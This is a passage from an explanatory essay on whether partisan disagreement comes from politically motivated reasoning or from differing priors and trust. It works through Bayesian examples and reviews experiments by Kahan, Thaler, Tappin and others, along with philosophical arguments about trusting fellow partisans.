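| High scorers, counts only | 64% correct | 31% correct | 33 points |
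| High scorers, with percentages | 64% correct | 62% correct | 2 points |
| Low scorers, counts only | 66% correct | 47% correct | 19 points |
| Low scorers, with percentages | 87% correct | 74% correct | 13 points |

Participants in both experiments received the percentages, so where the percentages appeared on the page seems to have mattered a great deal. Gustafsson and colleagues suspect that many participants skipped the paragraph. People may accept an unwelcome answer when they can see it in the table, even if they won't read four sentences to reach it.

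No group saw the table twice without help, so a second look could explain some of the improvement, but probably not most of it. People who got the paragraph also had a second look, and their bias hardly changed. The small sample is a bigger weakness. These figures come from only 171 people divided among four groups, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

Gustafsson and colleagues also describe an American experiment on forecasts. One forecast was that letting people carry concealed guns would prevent between 500 and 9,000 sexual assaults. Supporters of gun rights tended to think the higher numbers more likely, while people less favourable to guns tended to think the lower ones more likely. When the researchers added a picture showing that the middle of the range was most likely, the disagreement shrank substantially. Here too, people were less inclined to choose the answer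 they liked once the correct one was easy to see. Making the answer easier to see would not help with readers who think the numbers are false.

### Which half of the 2017 result stands

Later studies have mostly confirmed that people read a table better when the right answer suits their side, though the difference varies a lot and was absent for COVID-19. The finding that numeracy makes people more divided has not held up as a general rule. The original estimate was imprecise, and the best test so far, on a sample that one of the original authors approved, found an effect close to zero.

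Numerate people may still lose some of their advantage when a table is political. In the prayer room experiment with the explanatory paragraph, the most numerate participants read 89% of the skin cream tables correctly but 68% of the political ones. The least numerate did about equally badly on both, perhaps because their accuracy was already low. But the most numerate were no more inclined than others to favour their own side's answer.

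Polls still show wider party gaps among educated people on some questions. In Pew's climate survey, Democrats with more education were much more likely to say that humans are causing global warming, while education made almost no difference among Republicans. This resembles the 2017 result, in which ability helped only the side that liked the answer. But education is not the same as numeracy, and educated people may also follow politics more closely and know better what their party thinks. The people in Pew's survey have also had years to hear different things from different sources, whereas everyone in the experiments reads the same few numbers.

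## Different starting beliefs and different trust as an explanation

People who read a table in an experiment know they are supposed to take its numbers as given. Outside experiments, they also have to decide whether the numbers are true, and two people who want only the right answer can disagree about that.

Suppose a government agency reports that crime fell last year. Before seeing the report, three readers each think there is a 50% chance that crime fell, and none of them prefers either answer. They differ only in how they think the agency behaves.

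| What the reader thinks of the agency | Chance it reports a fall if crime fell | Chance it reports a fall if crime did not fall | Likelihood ratio | Reader's belief after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It usually gets crime right | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| It says the same thing whatever happened | 80% | 80% | 1 | 50% |
| It is keener to report a fall when there was none | 50% | 70% | 0.71 | 42% |

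Each reader starts at 50%, which is odds of 1 to 1, so their odds after the report equal the likelihood ratio. For the reader who trusts the agency, the odds are 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82% (4.5 out of 5.5).

It can be sensible to become less sure of a claim because somebody has affirmed it. Banks in trouble often announce that they are sound, which sound banks seldom do, so a depositor who hears such an announcement has reason to worry. The most suspicious reader in the table interprets the agency's statement in the same way. The three readers began with the same estimate and all applied Bayes' rule correctly, but they end up as much as 40 points apart because they trust the agency to different degrees. Any of them could still be wrong about how far to trust it.

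Trust also depends on what people already believe. Suppose two other readers both think there is a 50% chance that the agency is honest. An honest agency would report a fall 90% of the time if crime fell and 10% of the time if it didn't, while a dishonest one would report a fall 90% of the time in either case. Beforehand, one reader thinks it 80% likely that crime fell, and the other 20%. After the agency reports a fall, the first reader's trust in it drops from 50% to 45%, but the second reader's drops to 22%, because this reader thinks the report is probably false, and an honest agency would be unlikely to issue a false report. Both readers now think it more likely than before that crime fell, at 88% and 31%. But they now disagree about the agency too, and will give its next report different weight.

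This makes one of Kahan's experiments hard to interpret. Kahan and two colleagues showed people the credentials of scientists and asked whether each was an expert on global warming, nuclear waste or gun control. People were more willing to call a scientist an expert if the scientist took the position most common among those who shared their cultural outlook. Kahan counts this as motivated reasoning, but people who sincerely held those positions would also have reason to doubt a scientist who rejected them, much as most people would doubt a doctor who prescribed herbs for cancer.

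### When the same evidence moves people apart

A reader with a very firm belief can look stubborn while following Bayes' rule exactly. Someone who gives a claim one chance in 1,000, and then reads a report that is 4.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, will still think the claim is less than 0.5% likely. Brody (2022) calls such people "tenacious Bayesians" in *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians*.

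Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that two people can rationally move their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence, which psychologists had long thought irrational. If the two agree on how probable the evidence is when a claim is true and when it is false, they use the same likelihood ratio and must move the same way, however different their priors. They can move in opposite directions only if something besides the claim also affects what the evidence means, and they have different beliefs about it.

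Jern and colleagues give the example of an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is.

The same idea could explain why supporters and opponents of the death penalty both reported becoming more confident after reading one study on each side. Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters murder and an 80% chance that most experts think it doesn't. Bob thinks there is only a 20% chance that it deters murder and an 80% chance that most experts think it does. Both assume that when most experts are right, studies reach the right result 90% of the time. When most experts are wrong, their bias works against the truth, and studies are equally likely to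 reach either result.

On these assumptions, two studies disagree 18% of the time if the experts are right and 50% of the time if they are wrong. Reading two conflicting studies therefore makes both Alice and Bob more inclined to think the experts are wrong. Alice takes that as a reason to believe in deterrence and Bob takes it as a reason to doubt it, so her confidence in it rises from 80% to 88% and his falls from 20% to 12%.

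Jern and colleagues offer this explanation only as a possibility that the original experiment can't exclude. It requires each side to think that most experts disagree with its view, but Kahan reports that on climate change, nuclear waste and concealed handguns, each side tends to think the experts agree with its view. If Alice and Bob each thought the experts agreed with them, and nothing else changed, Alice's estimate would fall from 80% to 69% and Bob's would rise from 20% to 31%. The model can therefore predict that people move together as easily as that they move apart. There may also be little to explain, since later researchers have mostly failed to find people moving apart in this way.

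Jern and colleagues also tested whether people's beliefs move apart when they have no reason to prefer either answer. They gave 417 people a chart showing how common four invented diseases were among earlier patients with the same symptoms. The diseases fell into two classes, and participants judged which class a new patient's disease belonged to. Participants then saw two test results that pointed to different classes. In one group, the result that agreed with their first judgement indicated a common disease, and the other indicated a rare one. This group therefore had good reason to dismiss the conflicting result as a mistake and become surer of their first judgement.

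When the researchers began by asking which test was more likely to be right, 43% of this group became surer, compared with 22% of a comparison group whose tests named only the class. Another group saw numbers that should have made them less sure, and 63% became less sure, compared with 39% of the comparison group. So people can become more confident after reading mixed evidence without wanting anything to be true. But many participants didn't respond as the rule required. When the researchers didn't ask which test was more likely to be right, the most common reaction in the group that should have become surer was to become less sure.

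Researchers have built similar models for political questions. *Rational Irrationality* describes Bayesian models, fitted to experimental data on climate change, that reproduce how people's beliefs move in opposite directions. Another such model covers beliefs about fraud in the 2020 election.

### What a widening gap can show

Political scientists had been arguing about this since at least 1999, when Alan Gerber and Donald Green questioned the usual evidence for partisan bias. They pointed out that people with different prior beliefs can respond differently to the same information without violating Bayes' rule. John Bullock extended the argument in 2009. Gerber and Bullock later worked together on the experiments that paid people for correct answers.

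Kahan, who believes in politically motivated reasoning, illustrates the critics' point with six imaginary people. Three Democrats think it 33%, 67% and 91% likely that humans are warming the planet, and three Republicans think it 1%, 9% and 67% likely. All six agree that a study has a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning that its results are three times as likely if humans are warming the planet as if they aren't. Two of the Republicans have already read the study and taken it into account, so reading it again doesn't change their estimates. The third Republican's estimate rises from 1% to 3%, while the Democrats' estimates rise to 60%, 86% and 97%.

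Before the study, two of the three Democrats thought the claim was more likely true than false, and afterwards all three did. Only one of the three Republicans thought so, both before and after. The gap between the parties doubled, from 33 to 67 percentage points, even though everyone weighed the study correctly. Polls taken before and after a piece of news therefore can't show by themselves that either side is biased.

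Explanations of this kind have a limit. Under the usual form of Bayes' rule, people can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction. The reader who trusts the crime agency sees a 55% chance that it will report a fall, which would raise their belief in a fall to 82%, and a 45% chance that it won't, which would lower it to 11%. Weighted by those chances, the two average 50%, the reader's current belief.

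Yet people can often foresee how their opinions will change. Someone who takes a job in a very conservative town can guess that their opinions will drift to the right. The philosopher Kevin Dorst stresses in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that standard models can't accommodate such predictable changes. In *Rational Polarization*, he argues that differences in background beliefs or trust don't solve the problem, although he thinks predictable polarisation can be rational if we give up some of the standard assumptions. The problem is less serious for people who never ask how the news they follow will change their opinions, because they have no forecast to act on.

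### Why most experiments can't tell motive from trust

After Trump replaced Biden, the parties swapped places in the crime polls. Perhaps each side believed what suited it. But Trump had also chosen a new director of the FBI, so Republicans may have come to trust the bureau's figures more and Democrats less. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because they predict the same poll results.

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that almost all the research on climate opinions has this weakness, which they call the observational equivalence problem. The results are equally consistent with people wanting to reach a particular answer and with people wanting the truth but disagreeing about which sources are credible. In one experiment, Toby Bolsen and Druckman told people that scientists agree about human-caused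 climate change. This made most groups more likely to believe in it, but not Republicans who knew a lot about politics. Those Republicans may have resisted an unwelcome message, or they may have had little trust in climate scientists.

The same difficulty arises when people move away from a message. In another experiment, Republicans read one of eight appeals for government action on climate change, and three of the appeals reduced their support for such action. A reader who thinks a speaker is addressing the other side and has interests opposed to the reader's own may sensibly treat the advice as a guide to what not to do.

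Druckman and McGrath conclude that researchers have seldom shown that wanting a particular answer changed how someone judged the evidence, a link needed to establish motivated reasoning. They don't conclude that motivated reasoning is rare. They also don't assume that people who want the truth will find it. In one experiment they cite, both liberals and conservatives became less likely to believe that scientists agree after watching a video promoting a climate conspiracy theory.

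One way to test whether motives shape people's views is to change those motives. Bolsen, Druckman and a colleague gave people information about a 2007 American energy law and told some of them that Democrats or Republicans supported it. Participants who were told they would have to justify their view of the law ignored the endorsements. The other participants backed the law when told that their own party supported it and opposed it when told that the other party supported it.

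This result counts against the idea that people use endorsements only as information, because someone trying to be accurate would still have reason to listen to a party they trusted. But participants who had to justify themselves may have avoided relying on the endorsement because "my party likes it" is an embarrassing reason to give. The experiment also tested support for a law rather than belief in a fact.

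### Separating identity from earlier beliefs

Kahan uses three diagrams to distinguish accurate Bayesian reasoning, confirmation bias and politically motivated reasoning by where the likelihood ratio comes from. In a fourth diagram, identity shapes both the prior and the likelihood ratio. In that case, a researcher would find that people favour evidence that fits their priors, even though the priors did not affect how they judged it.

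The diagrams suggest a test in which researchers keep the evidence the same and change only what accepting it would mean for someone's group. The prior then stays the same, so any change in the weight given to the evidence must come from somewhere else. Kahan and colleagues did this with geoengineering, meaning technical ways of cooling the planet that would not require limits on industry. People with strong pro-market values rated evidence of global warming as stronger after reading about geoengineering. People with anti-market values who read about geoengineering rated the evidence as weaker than those who had instead read about the need for stricter emission limits.

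Existing beliefs about the climate can't easily explain this result, but trust might. Druckman and McGrath point out that people trust a source less when they suspect it of an ulterior motive. A free-market supporter may suspect climate scientists of wanting more regulation, and may trust them more after reading about a remedy that doesn't require any.

Different starting beliefs could also explain the result of the protest-film experiment, in which viewers saw the protesters as more intimidating if the viewers opposed the cause. Kahan and colleagues told some viewers that the protesters opposed abortion and others that they were campaigning for gay rights. Viewers could not have had earlier beliefs about this particular protest, but they did have beliefs about how such protesters usually behave. Someone who expects opponents of abortion to be aggressive may honestly read an unclear gesture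 as aggressive.

In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola says that scholars now mostly agree that a successful test must change people's motives experimentally, and argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly. Randomly assigning people to Team Spain or Team Greece came close, but those identities mattered little to anyone.

### Wanting one winner and expecting another

Before the 2016 presidential election, many people who wanted Trump to win expected Hillary Clinton to. In *The Heart Trumps the Head*, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017) used this to separate what people wanted from what they believed. They asked Americans which candidate they wanted to win and, on a scale from 0 to 100, how sure they were of who would win. Of the 811 people in the analysis, 405 wanted one candidate to win but expected the other to, and 314 of those were Trump supporters.

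Participants then read a passage about real polls, which stressed either that Clinton was likely to win or that Trump was, and marked the scale again. A Trump supporter who expected Clinton to win should have responded more to the Clinton passage if people favour evidence that fits their beliefs, and more to the Trump passage if they favour evidence that fits their wishes.

People's wishes mattered more than their expectations. They moved further towards the polls when these favoured the candidate they wanted, whatever they had expected. They also moved further when the polls were unexpected, but that was partly because many were already certain and could not become more so. Among the 370 who were less confident at the start, the typical person moved 3.1 points towards welcome polls and 0.7 towards unwelcome ones. In this group, whether the polls matched expectations made no clear difference.

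In Tappin and colleagues' full sample, whether the polls were welcome explained about 4% of the variation in how far people changed their beliefs, after controlling for the study's other measures. That is roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.2. Ditto and colleagues found a slightly higher average, 0.245, across 51 experiments, most of which did not separate what people wanted to be true from what they already believed. But those experiments measured how people judged information rather than how far it changed their minds, so comparing the two figures can't show what share of ordinary partisan bias comes from motive.

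The design assumes that people who wanted different winners trusted the polls equally, which may not be true. Some Trump supporters probably expected Clinton to win but also thought that pollsters were missing Trump's voters. For them, a poll with Trump ahead was strong evidence and one with Clinton ahead was weak evidence, regardless of what they hoped. The researchers randomized which polls people read about but couldn't randomize which candidate they wanted to win. Tappin himself later co-wrote an article arguing that the usual experiments on politically motivated reasoning often can't establish its cause.

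### A message that should change nothing

In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler removed priors from the comparison. He asked people factual questions with numerical answers, such as what the American murder rate was in 2016, at the end of Obama's presidency. Participants knew the rate had been 54 per million in 2008. They gave their median guess, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below.

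Suppose a Republican guesses 60, meaning they think the answer has a 50% chance of being above 60 and a 50% chance of being below it. They then get a message that the answer is greater than 60. It comes either from "True News", which is always right, or from "Fake News", which is always wrong, and they have to say how likely it is to be from True News. True News would send this message if the answer were above 60, and Fake News would send it if the answer were below 60. The participant considers these equally likely, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the message shouldn't change their opinion of the source.

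The same is true of a message that says "less than 60", and of any other guess, as long as it really is the person's median. People should give the two messages equal credit whether their priors are strong or weak. The sources have no reputation, so trust built up in the past can't affect the answer. If people find one message more credible because it suits their party, neither priors nor ordinary trust can explain it.

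Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018, and his main results come from 897 people who preferred one party to the other. Across nine political topics, they thought a message that suited their party was 9 percentage points more likely to be true than one that didn't. The difference was clear on eight of the nine topics, including crime, climate change and gun laws. Compared with messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, people trusted messages that suited their party about 4 points more and those that didn't about 5 points less.

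Stronger partisans were more biased. The difference was about 9 points for someone who rated the two parties 50 points apart on a feeling thermometer, and about 14 points for someone who rated them 100 points apart. Messages also affected beliefs about the questions themselves. Half the participants were allowed to revise their guesses, and they followed congenial messages more often than uncongenial ones. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and confirmed the main results.

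The argument depends on each guess being a true median. If Republicans wrote down a murder rate lower than they believed, they would have had good reason to trust a message saying the true rate was greater than their guess. People may not understand medians, but that alone wouldn't push the results towards their party. Thaler also asked for a range around each guess, and found similar results where the guess lay exactly in the middle of it. It is harder to rule out that people guessed quickly, then thought again when they saw the message and arrived at a more partisan belief. They spent no longer on congenial messages than on uncongenial ones, which doesn't support this explanation but doesn't exclude it either.

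Some participants may have answered to support their party rather than to report what they believed. They could earn points towards a $10 bonus for accurate answers, but a small exaggeration barely lowered their expected score. Someone who thought a message had a 50% chance of being true, and answered 60%, would on average lose 1 point out of a possible 100. Thaler replies that people who only wanted to support their party would already have done so in their first guess, and would have no reason to move it further. That is a fair reply, although someone who enjoys taking sides might well exaggerate again after the first guess.

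Two further objections concern who took part and what they read. Thaler recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and so did Tappin and colleagues. Kahan considers its workers unsuitable for this kind of research, partly because the conservatives among them may not be typical. In Thaler's sample, 76% of Republicans approved of Trump, compared with 87% in a Gallup poll at the time, so the bias may be larger among Republicans in general. The second objection is that real news seldom consists of a statement that the truth lies above or below the reader's own guess.

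### Changing the order of the information

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, looked for a test that would work with realistic information. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which someone learns two things doesn't affect what they finally believe. But if knowing a party's position gives people a motive to judge arguments unfairly, the position should affect them more when they learn it before the arguments than after.

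Participants read about real American ballot proposals that had supporters in both parties, along with endorsements from one party or the other and reasons for or against the proposal. An endorsement from their own party shifted their stated voting intentions more than twice as much as a favourable reason did. But it had no more effect when it came before the reasons than after them, and the experiment was large enough to rule out a substantial difference.

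So people relied heavily on their party, but there was no sign that this distorted how they took in the reasons. This fits Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's finding that a leader's position doesn't stop people from taking in arguments against it. However, the test could miss a motive that was there from the start. Participants expected their party to agree with them, so some may have taken a partisan view of a proposal before seeing any endorsement.

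In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari left out the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, the share who intended to vote for the proposal was about 7 points higher in the group that had to defend it than in the group that had to oppose it. The difference was nearly 12 points among people who knew their side before reading. As in the lawsuit experiment with students, knowing their side beforehand seems to have changed how people read the information. This experiment measured opinions about policies, and the results might be different for contested factual claims.

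### How much motive remains

Thaler's result gives the best indication of how large the effect of motive is once the effects of priors and ordinary trust are excluded. On average, participants gave political messages a 57% chance of being true, which works out to about 62% for congenial messages and 53% for uncongenial ones. This is roughly as if wanting a message to be true multiplied the odds they gave it by 1.2, and wanting it to be false divided them by 1.2.

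A bias of this size has little effect on how someone responds to a single report. The reader who trusted the crime agency went from 50% to 82%. With the bias, the same reader would have gone to 84% if they had badly wanted crime to have fallen, and to 79% if they had wanted it to have risen. A reader who thought the agency would say the same thing whatever happened stayed at 50%. Differences in trust can therefore affect people's response to one piece of news far more than motive does.

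As with the ten gun law studies, a small bias can add up. If the same bias affected ten separate welcome reports, it would multiply the odds by about 6 and take someone from 50% to 86%, even if the reports contained no real evidence. Thaler models a wish as an extra piece of evidence that comes with each new message, so the bias would accumulate in this way, but his experiment didn't follow anyone long enough to test this. He also expects clear evidence to bring people's beliefs closer together, because motive adds to what they learn without replacing it.

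Motive may also partly shape trust. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* presents a model in which people who want to think well of a politician also change their minds about related matters, such as how biased a critical newspaper is. In an experiment, someone who distrusts the FBI because its figures embarrassed their party would look like an honest reader with a low opinion of the source. Researchers who subtract everything that trust can explain may therefore subtract some of the effect of motive as well.

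The evidence that some motive remains is fairly strong, because Thaler's messages, the randomly assigned teams and the blind ratings in *Of preferences and priors* test for it in quite different ways and have different weaknesses. But none of these experiments measures what share of a real party gap comes from motive. On a question like crime, where the figures are public and fairly clear, different levels of trust in the FBI could explain more of the gap than a bias of this size, unless the bias has built up over years of news.

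## Whether it can be reasonable to side with one's group

If Republicans and Democrats disagree about crime partly because they trust different sources, neither side is necessarily reasoning badly. But people can trust the wrong sources, and experiments on how people treat evidence don't settle how they ought to treat it. Philosophers who debate this usually ask what someone who wants the truth should do. A barber who agrees with his customers about the climate protects his income, but the money they spend at his shop is no evidence that they are right.

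### Trusting people who share one's values

Few voters can work out for themselves what a higher minimum wage would do to employment, so they have to rely on somebody. Rini (2017), in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology*, argues that giving extra credit to fellow partisans is not always a fault. Woodard, in *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, reconstructs the argument in order to criticise it. In outline, it runs:

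1. People cannot investigate most political questions themselves, so they must rely on others.
2. A person's party shows roughly what that person values.
3. It is reasonable to rely on people who share one's values.
4. So it can be reasonable to rely on fellow partisans.

The third premise is more convincing for values than for facts. Woodard compares two people who follow Senator Bernie Sanders. One supports a $15 minimum wage simply because Sanders does. The other supports it because they believe his claim that it would reduce poverty without causing job losses. If the first person shares Sanders's values, they might well have reached the same view by studying the question. But sharing his values gives the second person little reason to think he is right about jobs.

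Van Doorn (2024), in *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information*, extends the argument to facts. People with shared interests have less reason to deceive each other, particularly in a heated dispute. However, van Doorn acknowledges that politicians mostly speak in public, where a lie meant for opponents would also deceive supporters. Politicians may even gain most by misleading their own supporters, who are most likely to believe them.

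Van Doorn adds that members of a group know things outsiders don't. That is a good reason to believe a farmer about the local hospital, but not about the national murder rate.

His most interesting argument is about how much evidence is enough. Someone whose town depends on an industry that climate rules would damage may want stronger evidence of warming than a scientist who gives little thought to that damage. That person has a fair reason to discount the scientist's bare assurance that the evidence is good enough. But the cost of a policy affects how sure people should be before adopting it, not how probable it is that humans are warming the planet.

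Woodard objects mainly to the second premise. Supporters often take their values from their party, and when they do, sharing those values isn't evidence that the party has judged well. She cites the political scientist Matthew Levendusky, who studied people whose party no longer matched their position on an issue. They changed their position in 53% of cases and their party in only 28%. Van Doorn replies that these people may have learned from better-informed leaders. He points out that in one experiment, people also moved towards positions taken by the other party's leader, which loyalty wouldn't explain. The figures alone don't show which of them is right.

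Evidence on how well party loyalty guides voters is more damaging to the case for it. Woodard describes research by Richard Lau and David Redlawsk in which voters who knew little about politics were less likely to choose the candidate who best fitted their own values if they relied on shortcuts such as party labels. Only knowledgeable voters generally did better with these shortcuts, and even their chance of choosing correctly fell from 77% to 58% when the other party's candidate held untypical views. Relying on party therefore seems least useful to voters who know little about politics, although they have the greatest need for guidance.

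People also extend this trust to matters that have nothing to do with politics. In an experiment by Joseph Marks and colleagues, participants sorted invented shapes and could ask others for advice. They preferred advisers who shared their politics to advisers who were more accurate, even though they could see how well each adviser had done. Van Doorn suggests that participants expected like-minded people to be less likely to fool around on a trivial task. But participants should have given the advisers' records more weight than that guess.

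Consistent with these results, Millar (2023) concludes in *Partisan Epistemology and Misplaced Trust* that trusting fellow partisans is generally reasonable, but that people rely on them too much when better sources are available. He cites a Gallup poll from September 2020, when anyone could look up the death counts, in which 40% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats said that flu caused more deaths than COVID-19.

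Rini's defence can apply to an individual believer, but only on questions where members of that person's party tend to be right. If the party's sources are unreliable, its supporters adopt their mistakes.

### Sensible people and bad information

The philosopher Neil Levy argues that people who inherit mistakes in this way may still have reasoned well. His argument, which van Doorn and Woodard both discuss, is roughly this:

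1. Ordinary people learn about subjects such as climate science through chains of testimony that run from apparent experts through commentators to friends.
2. It is reasonable to rely on such a chain when the people in it seem competent and well-meaning and agree with one another.
3. Interested parties can pollute the chain with false or selective claims that look like expertise.
4. So people can arrive at false beliefs by responding reasonably to what they hear.

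Evidence can be polluted without anyone faking a study. Suppose a product is harmful, and 20 small, honest studies test it. By chance, five of them find no harm, and the manufacturer publicises only those five. A reader who takes each one at face value will become steadily more inclined to think the product is harmless.

According to Woodard, the philosopher Alex Worsnip objects that Levy treats a person's pattern of trust as beyond criticism. If trust alone made it reasonable to believe a source, anyone who trusted a fraud could reasonably believe what the fraud said. Someone who cannot tell which of two conflicting sources is right should be in doubt rather than side with the one they like. In *The Obligation to Diversify One's Sources*, Worsnip argues that people have an obligation to use a wider range of sources rather than rely on partisan news.

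Levy is right that people can't be faulted much for passing over better sources they couldn't have recognised. But his argument excuses doubt more easily than confident denial. A conservative who thinks climate scientists would announce warming whatever they found has reason to ignore their announcements, but ignoring them leaves the question open. To be confident that humans are not warming the planet, that person also needs a reliable source that says so.

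A person can have good reason to trust an unreliable source. Joshi, in *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation*, imagines two medieval doctors trying to cure a patient of the plague. Each may have good grounds for thinking that both of them are better than chance at finding a cure, although both are worse. When they disagree, each should become less confident. Levy's argument therefore excuses a single believer even when the sources are bad, but it doesn't give the believer a reason to keep the belief after learning that they are bad.

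### Checking unwelcome evidence harder

In 2008 the philosopher Thomas Kelly pointed out that how strongly a result supports a claim depends on what other explanations a person has thought of. People think of more explanations where they look harder. This suggests a defence of uneven scrutiny:

1. Nobody has time to check every study closely.
2. A result that conflicts with well-supported beliefs is more likely to be mistaken than one that fits them.
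3. So it makes sense to look harder for flaws in the conflicting result.
4. Any flaw that a person finds is real evidence, which they should take into account.
5. So people with different starting beliefs can reasonably end up further apart after reading the same studies.

This justifies extra scrutiny of surprising evidence, which is not always unwelcome. Someone who hopes a gun law works but expects it to fail should look hardest at studies that find it does work. The second premise also assumes that the starting beliefs are well supported. If they came from bad sources, extra scrutiny of conflicting evidence makes their errors harder to correct.

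Dorst argues that predictable shifts of opinion can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the right response to it isn't obvious. Suppose half of all studies of gun laws have a serious flaw. A reader who checks a flawed study spots the flaw and becomes certain of it. A reader who checks a sound study finds no flaw but can't rule out having missed one, and so still puts the chance of a flaw at about 33%. Both readers started at 50% and moved closer to the truth, but the average of their estimates rose to 67%, so checking studies predictably lowers people's opinion of them.

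In MIT News' *How do reasonable people disagree?*, Dorst says that people move in opposite directions because they look for flaws "in different places". If a law's supporters check the unfavourable studies and its opponents check the favourable ones, their views will move further apart, even though each side becomes more accurate about the studies it checked.

People who know that they check evidence unevenly should still be less confident in their conclusions. Suppose a supporter of the law starts at 50% and knows of four favourable and four unfavourable studies. Each sound favourable study multiplies the odds by 3, each sound unfavourable one divides them by 3, and a seriously flawed study should not change them. The supporter checks only the unfavourable studies and finds that two are seriously flawed. The remaining four favourable and two unfavourable studies give odds of 9 to 1, or 90%.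 But since half of the unfavourable studies were flawed, about half of the favourable ones probably are too. Discounting two of those brings the supporter back to 50%.

The supporter may have correctly judged every study they checked and gone wrong only by taking the others at face value. People are bad at noticing their own biases, but a partisan can learn that most partisans check unevenly, which is reason enough to make some correction. So this defence fully applies to an individual believer only while they have no reason to suspect that their own checking is uneven.

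The philosopher Carolina Flores argued in 2025 that scrutiny driven by loyalty can bring people closer to the truth when the available evidence is skewed against their group. In the 19th century, medical experts agreed that long-distance running was very dangerous for women. Women could not enter races, so hardly anyone had seen evidence to the contrary. A woman who wanted the claim to be false had a motive to look for the flaws in it, and her bias would have partly offset the bias in the evidence.

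It is hard to know when this argument applies. A conservative may think that universities skew the evidence, and a liberal may think that corporations do. Flores accepts that people can easily be wrong about this, and that they therefore can't use the argument to decide how to treat evidence. If the evidence was fair to begin with, a bias against it takes them further from the truth.

### Whether one party can be right about everything

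Loyal partisans accept their party's answers on many questions at once. Joshi (2020), in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, argues that this should worry them:

1. The parties disagree on many questions that are logically unrelated, so that an answer to one doesn't commit anyone to an answer to another.
2. If one party is right on all of them, the other is wrong on all of them.
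3. Ignorant people would be right about half the time, so being wrong every time needs a special explanation.
4. No convincing explanation is available.
5. So partisans should doubt that their party is right on all these questions.

Joshi cites a survey that asked 406 people about nine issues, including abortion, guns, immigration and the minimum wage. The correlation between political identity and each answer was about 0.5, higher than the typical correlation of about 0.4 between height and weight among male students. Even if a party had an 80% chance of being right on each of nine unrelated questions, it would have only a 13% chance of being right on all nine.

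A single error can cause many others, as when an engineer with the wrong figure for the moon's gravity gets every landing calculation wrong. But Joshi can find no comparable error behind a party's views on both guns and the minimum wage. Nor does he think that one side's distrust of experts explains the pattern, since conservatives reject expert opinion on the climate but often agree with economists more than liberals do. He considers differences in moral outlook the most promising explanation, because a mistaken moral outlook could affect many issues, though this would explain moral errors better than factual ones.

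Hedden replies in *The Rational Partisan* that agreeing with a large group on many questions can be a sign that one's answers are right. Suppose a million people think independently about ten yes-or-no questions, and each has a 60% chance of being right on each question. About 6,000 will get all ten right, while only about 4,000 will share any particular set of answers with one mistake. So the most common set of answers will be the correct one. Other groups may form because people copy a leader, but anyone who is right about everything will almost certainly belong to some group.

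The reply supports partisans less than it seems to. Those 6,000 people are 0.6% of the population, far fewer than support a major party, and Hedden accepts that the group with the right answers need not be large or prominent. In his model, someone who sees two groups disagree and has no other evidence should be only about 50% confident in either side's answer. He and Joshi largely agree on this point.

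Hedden and Joshi differ over how far direct evidence can restore a person's confidence. Hedden thinks it can justify being much more than 50% sure, so a Democrat who knows the evidence on warming need not drop to 50% because Republicans disagree. Joshi doesn't think that finding the evidence convincing is enough. He imagines an experiment in which people read statistics on pet therapy. The researchers have influenced some of them beforehand, and most of that group conclude that the therapy works, while most of the others conclude that it doesn't. He thinks a participant who is convinced that it works, but doesn't know which group they were in, should become less sure, even if the statistics do support the therapy. On either view, the argument counts against accepting an answer merely because it is the party's. Switching sides on a few questions at random would make no sense as a response.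 Joshi suggests becoming less confident in general, or reading the other side's sources and seeing which of one's views still seem right.

### What a society gains from stubborn groups

If everyone followed that advice, there might be fewer people willing to defend an unpopular view that turns out to be right. Several philosophers, including Bjørn Hallsson and Klemens Kappel, Maxime Lepoutre, and Flores, have defended stubbornness for what it does for a whole community. Their arguments have a common core:

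1. People search harder for evidence and for mistakes when they have a view to defend.
2. Groups that defend rival views will therefore find more between them than people who all follow the current balance of evidence.
3. If the groups share what they find, and give way when the case against them is strong enough, false views will tend to lose.
4. So a society can learn more when its groups are somewhat stubborn.

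When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause many stomach ulcers, other scientists ridiculed them, because the evidence suggested that bacteria couldn't live in stomach acid. They persisted and were right. The philosopher Kevin Zollman has modelled how such persistence can help science. In his model, scientists choose between two theories, test the one that looks more promising and share their results. If early tests of the better theory go badly by chance, everyone may abandon it, and nobody collects the evidence that would show it is better. A few stubborn scientists can prevent this by continuing to test it.

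But a person can defend or test a theory without believing it. Marshall could have run the same experiments while thinking there was only a one in five chance that bacteria caused ulcers, just as a lawyer can argue for a client who may be guilty. Perhaps people work harder for a view they believe. Even so, if society benefits when groups stubbornly defend different theories, that gives no member a reason to think their own group's theory is true. If ten groups defend ten incompatible theories, at least nine are wrong.

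Flores argues that the group benefits only if its members use sound methods, share evidence across group lines and trust outsiders enough to listen, and concedes that American partisans may not do so. The experiments on persuasion are fairly encouraging about listening. People moved towards good arguments even when their own leader disagreed, and Fox viewers learned from CNN when they were paid to watch it, though few watched it otherwise. A society can tolerate some groups with bad sources as long as others can show them their mistakes. If each group hears only its own side, nobody corrects those mistakes, and stubbornness merely preserves them.

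## What group discussion does to partisan disagreement

In most of the experiments so far, people judged evidence on their own. Outside experiments, they also discuss the news with friends, relatives and strangers online. A group that pools what its members know could correct mistakes each would have made alone, or make them all surer of the same mistake. Researchers have found both results, in groups that worked in very different ways.

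### Talking to people who already agree

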